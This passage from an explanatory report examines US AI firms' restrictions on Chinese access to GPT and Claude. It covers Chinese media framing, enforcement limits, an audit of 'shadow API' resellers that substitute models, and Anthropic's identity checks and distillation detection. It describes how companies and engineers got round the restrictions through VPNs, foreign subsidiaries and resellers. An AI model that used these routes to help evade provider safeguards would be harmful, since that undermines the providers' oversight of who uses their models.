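Dong reported that Chinese vendors had started a price war over tokens before OpenAI's announcement, so a developer who switched in July may simply have wanted a cheaper model.

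Chinese models were also improving. By 27 June 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2 had reached the top of a ranking of open models published by Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Alibaba had finished training Qwen2 before OpenAI sent its emails on 25 June, so the block cannot explain its quality. Anyone could download the model and run it without depending on a foreign supplier.

American chip controls had been in force for almost two years. They left Chinese labs with less computing power, but also gave them a reason to build more efficient models and gave the Chinese government a reason to support domestic suppliers.

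Chinese regulators favoured domestic models too. In February 2023 they told companies including Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT to the public, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Lu cites. That instruction and the registration requirement gave companies building chatbots for the Chinese public good reason to choose a Chinese model, whatever OpenAI did.

American companies can buy from OpenAI and Anthropic freely, but many still use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee attributed this to the models' cost, the ability to customize them, and performance close to that of the leading models. Those advantages can evidently win customers even when access to American models is unrestricted. They have limits, though, since ByteDance develops its own models and still buys OpenAI's on a very large scale.

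Lo similarly predicted that foreigners shut out of Anthropic's best models by the US government order would mostly switch to "good enough" Chinese ones. The order ended too soon to test this.

Better data could separate the effect of the block from these other causes. Azure makes this possible, because its business customers kept GPT while developers who bought directly from OpenAI faced the block. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average direct customer's monthly use of Chinese models rose from 10 to 50 million tokens between May and September 2024. Suppose that similar companies on Azure went from 10 to 40 million. The effect of the block would then be

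(50 − 10) − (40 − 10) = 10 million tokens a month.

In this example, the block accounts for a quarter of the direct customers' growth. Price cuts and better models, which were available to both groups, account for the rest. The method works only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the block, which is doubtful if Azure attracted larger or more cautious companies. Microsoft's change in October 2024 would allow a second test, because individual developers lost Azure access on a known date while companies kept it.

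Researchers could study Anthropic's rule by comparing overseas companies that are 55% Chinese-owned with ones that are 45% Chinese-owned. The comparison would be imperfect because a 45% stake can still give Chinese owners control.

Neither comparison is possible without customer records from the vendors and Microsoft. On the available evidence, the restrictions probably led some small developers to switch to Chinese models sooner than they would have anyway. There is much less reason to think the restrictions improved those models. Vendors that were cutting prices and giving away tokens can't have earned much from the new customers at first, and strong models such as Qwen2 already existed.

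### How did Chinese-language media report the restrictions?

The Securities Times, a state-owned financial newspaper, reported the 2024 story early, and Reuters' *OpenAI to cut access to tools for developers in China* credited its report on 25 June. The Securities Times (2024) described the "termination of API services to China", in English translation. Many other outlets used the word 断供 (*duangong*), which means cutting off supply. The word describes what happened to developers whose requests stopped getting through, but it also implies that OpenAI had agreed to supply them, which it had not.

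In *OpenAI“断供”中国影响有多大?*, an early report for the Chinese edition of the state-run Global Times, 陈 and 刘 (Chen and Liu, 2024) asked how much the cutoff would matter. In *7月9日執行!OpenAI停止不支持國家API,國內大模型將迎新機遇?*, another early report, the business outlet 格隆匯 (Gelonghui) asked whether domestic models would gain a new opportunity.

| Outlet | Cutoff or old rule? | Who or what was to blame? | Harm or opportunity? |
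|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Times (state-owned financial press, 2024) | Termination, though a source said OpenAI had never served China directly | Legal compliance and data security; speculation about a new OpenAI board member | Both |
| Chen and Liu (state press, 2024) | Cutoff, in quotation marks | The American habit of treating ordinary exchanges as security matters | Limited harm; a task for leading Chinese firms |
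| Zhao (state press, 2024) | Cutoff | The political climate in the United States | Mostly opportunity |
| 格隆匯 (business press, 2024) | Tighter enforcement of an old rule | Wider automatic detection, or policy pressure on OpenAI | Possible opportunity |
| Data STUDIO (technology account, 2025) | A new and total ban | Anthropic's stated legal and security concerns | A reason to adopt domestic models |

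格隆匯 gave the most accurate account of the rule, explaining that it was not aimed only at Chinese users and that OpenAI was tightening controls on places that had never been on its list. uSMART called the measure a cutoff but also said that OpenAI had never officially served the Chinese market. Readers could learn from either article that the rule was old, but not from uSMART's headline alone.

The state press was more inclined to blame American politics. The Securities Times's speculation concerned Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and had joined OpenAI's board that month. Zhao reported that Microsoft had kept its Azure service open, and took this as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed about China. Azure's continued availability weakens the political explanation, because Microsoft was subject to the same American laws and political climate.

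Some of the people quoted also criticized Chinese companies. Liang Huaixin, a researcher at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Chen and Liu that the industry should adopt standards to limit "shell" models, meaning foreign models under a Chinese brand. Zhao quoted an unnamed manager at a Chinese AI service provider who said that some companies had presented OpenAI's technology as their own. Zhu Feida, a computer scientist in Singapore, compared the block to a mirror from Chinese folklore that reveals demons in disguise. This helps explain the optimistic tone, because if the companies most at risk were impostors, their failure would be good for the industry. But companies that were open about using OpenAI's models depended on the API too, and most of the experts quoted gave no figures for how many companies of either kind would fail.

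The English editions of state media gave much the same account. *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers* (Zhang, 2024), in China Daily, said that OpenAI had "exited the mainland market", which overstates its earlier presence there. *Observers warn of risks of further 'de-coupling' following OpenAI suspending service* (2024), in the English edition of the Global Times, blamed Washington more directly than the paper's Chinese articles did.

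Coverage of Anthropic's rule in 2025 had better reason to call it new, because the ownership restriction was new. CGTN called it an expansion and noted that companies based in China were already excluded. It also reported that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun did not know the details but opposed "politicizing trade and sci-tech issues". Chinese technology accounts mostly relayed Anthropic's reasons, sometimes with errors. *Why Anthropic Is Banning Claude Access for Companies Linked to China* summarizes IT Services Circle in English as saying that the rule applied to entities from adversary states designated by the US government, but Anthropic uses its own list of supported regions. Data STUDIO's headline said there were "no workarounds anywhere". But Ant's employees were still using Claude through the company's Singapore entity in 2026, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to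 close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*.

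## Can the restrictions be enforced?

The restrictions depend on where the sender of a request is and who owns the sender's employer. A request to Claude or GPT comes with an account, an internet address and some text, but no proof of either fact. OpenAI and Anthropic have to infer both, and they can get either one wrong.

### What can the companies observe?

Location is the easiest to estimate. The internet address on a request usually points to a country, but it belongs to the last machine that passed the request on. That machine may be a VPN server in Tokyo forwarding traffic from Shanghai. It may also be a server in a data centre running someone's app, as with the Cloudflare customer OpenAI warned in 2024.

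Anthropic therefore looks for other signs, including the time zone on a user's computer, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. The time zone is weak evidence on its own, because clocks in Beijing, Singapore and Perth show the same time, and an engineer from Shanghai visiting Paris may never change the setting. *Claude封号简史* (2026), a short history of Claude bans published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a forum user whose three Claude accounts all still worked even though the user's computer was set to Shanghai time and the Chinese language.

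An identity document shows who a user is, but not where the user is today or who employs them.

Ownership is even harder to check than location, because network traffic doesn't reveal it. Anthropic can look up a customer's shareholders, but not every country makes its company register public, and a chain of holding companies may be spread across several registers. Agreements that give a minority owner control are usually private. Anthropic's terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable identity checks, but Anthropic first needs a reason to request one.

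An intermediary can hide both where customers are and who owns them. A reseller's customers often share one API key, so the AI company sees a single busy account, which may be in a supported country and have an acceptable owner. If the company closes the account, it cuts off everyone using it, including people it would be willing to serve.

### What did the Financial Times find in July 2026?

Staff at Ant and ByteDance, two Chinese groups that Anthropic's ownership rule excludes, were still using Claude in 2026. Investing.com's *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) attributes this to a *Financial Times* report of 2 July, which cited people familiar with the matter. Ant had given employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an intranet connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance did not supply access itself, but in 2026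 it began reimbursing engineers for personal Claude subscriptions, according to five employees in the account that OODA Loop summarizes. Free Press Journal adds that the engineers connected through VPNs, and that some companies used foreign subsidiaries and cloud platforms, including Microsoft's Azure.

Anthropic had a better chance of spotting Ant than of spotting ByteDance. Ant's accounts belonged to a corporate customer, whose ownership Anthropic could in principle check. ByteDance's engineers held private subscriptions, which may contain no reference to ByteDance. When a customer buys access through a cloud platform, the cloud company normally holds the contract and billing details, so Anthropic depends on that company to apply the rule.

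The access reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law, a finding Il Sole 24 Ore also relays. American export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation either, as Fortune noted that June. Smuggling AI chips into China can lead to prosecution, while an engineer with a prohibited Claude subscription mainly risks losing it. Anthropic has to find violations itself, and can then close accounts and perhaps sue for breach of contract.

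In its reply, Anthropic said it prohibits using Claude in unsupported regions and helping others do so. It described itself as the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their subsidiaries abroad. It also said it enforces the policy with detection systems that keep changing, and works with partners to identify and ban accounts.

### Do resellers sell the models they advertise?

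Many people in China reach American models through resellers, or "transfer stations" (中转站). *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audits these services to see whether they deliver what they advertise. It calls them "shadow APIs", meaning businesses that get round regional restrictions, sell access through their own credentials and do not document where the requests go.

To find them, the team started with 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences in 2024. Of these, 92 used language models through an API, and 21 of the 92 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the same web addresses, which led to 17 services and 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly disclose their identities ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had shut down when the team wrote up its results.

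The team then tested three popular services between September and December 2025. It bought access to eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each service, for 24 combinations of service and model ("endpoints"). It put the same exam questions to the official APIs and the resellers, three times each, and compared the scores.

It also took a "fingerprint" of each endpoint by sending it a fixed set of questions and comparing the style of its answers with the style of known models' answers. In a trial where the team already knew which model was answering, this method identified the model correctly 96% of the time.

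Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an essay on OpenAI's new rule for intermediaries, cites two results from the audit: a performance gap of up to 47.21 percentage points and a failure rate of 45.83% in the fingerprint tests. Both figures are in the paper, but the first is for a Google model, Gemini-2.5-flash, not for OpenAI's API as the essay presents it. On questions from American medical licensing exams, the model scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. On mathematics and science questions, the average gaps ranged from 2.6 to 9.8 points.

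Gemini-2.5-flash also passed the fingerprint test at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have run the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or turned off to save money, so the largest gap in the audit may not be caused by fake models. The essay attributes the lower quality mainly to resellers limiting and filtering requests, but the audit did not establish a cause.

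The 45.83% failure rate represents 11 of 24 endpoints. Sorting the paper's results by company shows that most of the 11 supplied a different model than the one they claimed to offer, but from the same company.

| Sold as a model from | Endpoints | Matched the advertised model | Matched another model from that company | Matched another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
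| Google | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 13 | 7 | 4 |

In four of the 11 failures, the buyer apparently received a newer or larger model than the one advertised. The three OpenAI failures in the last column were worse, because they matched small Chinese models that anyone can download. One of those endpoints cost the full official price of GPT-5. Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict how far accuracy fell.

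The sample is small, and the team chose the three services partly for their popularity, so the results may not hold for the rest of the market. A fingerprint is also evidence, but not proof, of which model answered. The team tested no Claude endpoints.

The table's last column shows that the fingerprint pointed to a model from the right company at 15 of the 18 endpoints sold as OpenAI or Google models. Those resellers apparently had real access, so the regional restrictions had failed to stop them. At the other three, the fingerprint did not point to the right company, so the restrictions had held, though buyers did not know it.

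This makes users' reports less reliable evidence of a leak. A developer in Guangzhou who says GPT-5 still works may be honestly mistaken, and counts of resold traffic will overstate how much American AI gets through. A lab that distils through a reseller could likewise pay for GPT-5's answers but train its own model on those of a much weaker one. Labs that run their own accounts avoid this problem.

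Scientific work is also affected, because some of the 187 papers, 116 of which had been peer reviewed, may credit their results to the wrong model.

### How do the companies try to close the gaps?

Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can ask for verification when someone opens certain features or during a routine check. It can also ask after access from an unsupported region or unauthorized resale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

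The identity check links an account to a real person, but it cannot show who uses the account later. Soon after the checks began, sellers were advertising accounts that had supposedly passed, according to a *Wired* investigation that Huxiu describes.

Anthropic also monitors what accounts do. In a technical post in October 2026, it said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, some of them less than two hours after the activity began. It put the false-alarm rate of its detector for certain distillation requests below 0.1%. That sounds negligible, but nearly all requests are innocent. Take a million requests, of which 1,000 belong to a distillation campaign, and a detector that catches 900 of those. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it also flags

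999,000 × 0.001 = 999

innocent requests, so more than half of its alarms are false. The mix of requests and the catch rate are invented, but the problem arises whenever the behaviour is rare. Anthropic therefore has good reason to judge an account by its pattern over time, and it said that persistent attempts to extract Claude's reasoning could lead to limits or a ban.

Claude Code reportedly contained undisclosed code that could flag users in China or with links to a Chinese lab, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic called it an experiment from March to stop account abuse. After the reports, Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, which helped enforce Anthropic's existing rule excluding the company.

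OpenAI has concentrated on intermediaries. Since 20 November 2026, model gateways have needed its approval to offer direct access to its models, but apps that only use a model for their own features do not need approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that approved gateways must meet OpenAI's safety standards, investigate suspected misuse and align their enforcement. According to Huxiu, this should prevent a user banned by one gateway from moving to another. OpenAI also lets customers attach a code to each request that tells end users apart without revealing who they are, so it can act against one person instead of closing a key that hundreds share.

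The Huxiu essay argues that OpenAI chose to license intermediaries instead of eliminating them. It compares OpenAI to the imperial court in the novel *Water Margin*, which pardons outlaws and sends them to fight its other enemies. Approved gateways would reach customers that OpenAI cannot, handle small and risky accounts for it, and watch for distillation. The essay acknowledges that its argument is partly speculation.

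The rule fits the idea of licensing, since it creates an approval process rather than a ban. The motives the essay attributes to OpenAI are harder to support. OpenAI's stated aim is to keep safeguards consistent wherever people reach its models, and nothing in the reported rule allows an approved gateway to serve China. The essay also assumes that OpenAI could easily shut down the resellers, but resellers of Claude were still in business in mid-2026 despite Anthropic's efforts to stop them.

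The approval rule will probably affect the more visible gateways most. OpenRouter, a large American one, publishes its prices and has a good chance of approval. Another gateway, b.ai, is likely to have more trouble, according to the essay. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched it in May 2026, and it had over two million users by July. It offers anonymous login and payment, which are hard to reconcile with a duty to investigate users. Sellers who draw on pools of stolen or shared accounts never had OpenAI's permission, so the rule changes little for them.

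### What do the checks cost legitimate users?

In October 2026, users with Russian passports complained that Anthropic had closed their accounts immediately after they uploaded the passports. One lived on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, and had paid for his subscription two days earlier, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026). Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. A user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic cited "a large number of signals" of policy violations without naming any.

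Some holders of Chinese passports reported that they passed a check and kept using Claude. Another reported passing a check on 31 October, facing a second on 12 November and then losing the account, according to EconoTimes.

Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality led to the closures, and its published policy does not mention citizenship. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone led to them.

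Other explanations are possible. Anthropic's help page lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban after verification. That rule would apply to a Russian who signed up in Moscow and later moved to New Zealand. The Chinese cases suggest that Anthropic doesn't automatically ban everyone with a passport from an unsupported region, but it could still treat the passport as one signal among several. People who pass a check have little reason to post about it, so the complaints don't show how common closures are.

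According to *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* (Jin, 2026), VPN users reported a separate wave of account closures in early October, although Anthropic had announced no policy change. Someone in Berlin who uses a VPN for privacy can look much like someone in Moscow who uses one to reach Claude.

Anthropic had published no count of identity checks by 12 November. Huxiu reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts for violations of every kind in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, which is 10.6% of the appeals and about 0.4% of the bans. Neither percentage shows how often bans were mistaken, because operators of fake accounts have little reason to appeal and some innocent users give up.

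### Can a leaky rule still work?

A rule can be useful even if some users get around it. It can make access more expensive, keep violations small and give the company grounds to close an account without first proving distillation. This is the best reply to sceptics who point to Ant's accounts or the resellers.

The evidence is clearest on the last of these, at least for public products. ByteDance's programming tool Trae dropped Claude after the ownership rule, but ByteDance's engineers could still use Claude privately.

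The restrictions have not made access expensive, but buying from resellers carries risks. Resellers that draw on account pools can charge as little as 5% to 30% of the official price, according to a Huxiu essay. Their customers may get a different model from the one they paid for, or suddenly lose the service. The essay also cites a study of 428 resellers, which found that nine injected malicious code and 17 tried to steal Amazon cloud login details that the researchers had planted as bait.

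Violations still occurred on a large scale in 2026. Customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its rules provided 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of the year, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, according to its stock market filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). The figure covers every kind of violation but leaves out customers Anthropic failed to identify. Huxiu gives no evidence for its view that Chinese users account for much of this revenue. Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, so it has a financial reason not to be too strict.

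The campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba was also very large, but it needed about 25,000 accounts. If Anthropic had closed each account after a tenth as many exchanges, collecting the same total would have taken 250,000 accounts. At a hypothetical price of $20 per account, the cost would rise from $500,000 to $5 million, which a company of Alibaba's size could easily pay. Finding 250,000 people willing to show a passport and their face would be much harder. Identity checks could therefore limit scale more than cost does, provided that Anthropic applies them before an account has collected much. The most useful figure here would be the number of exchanges a typical distillation account completes before it closes, but Anthropic has said only that some accounts lasted less than two hours.
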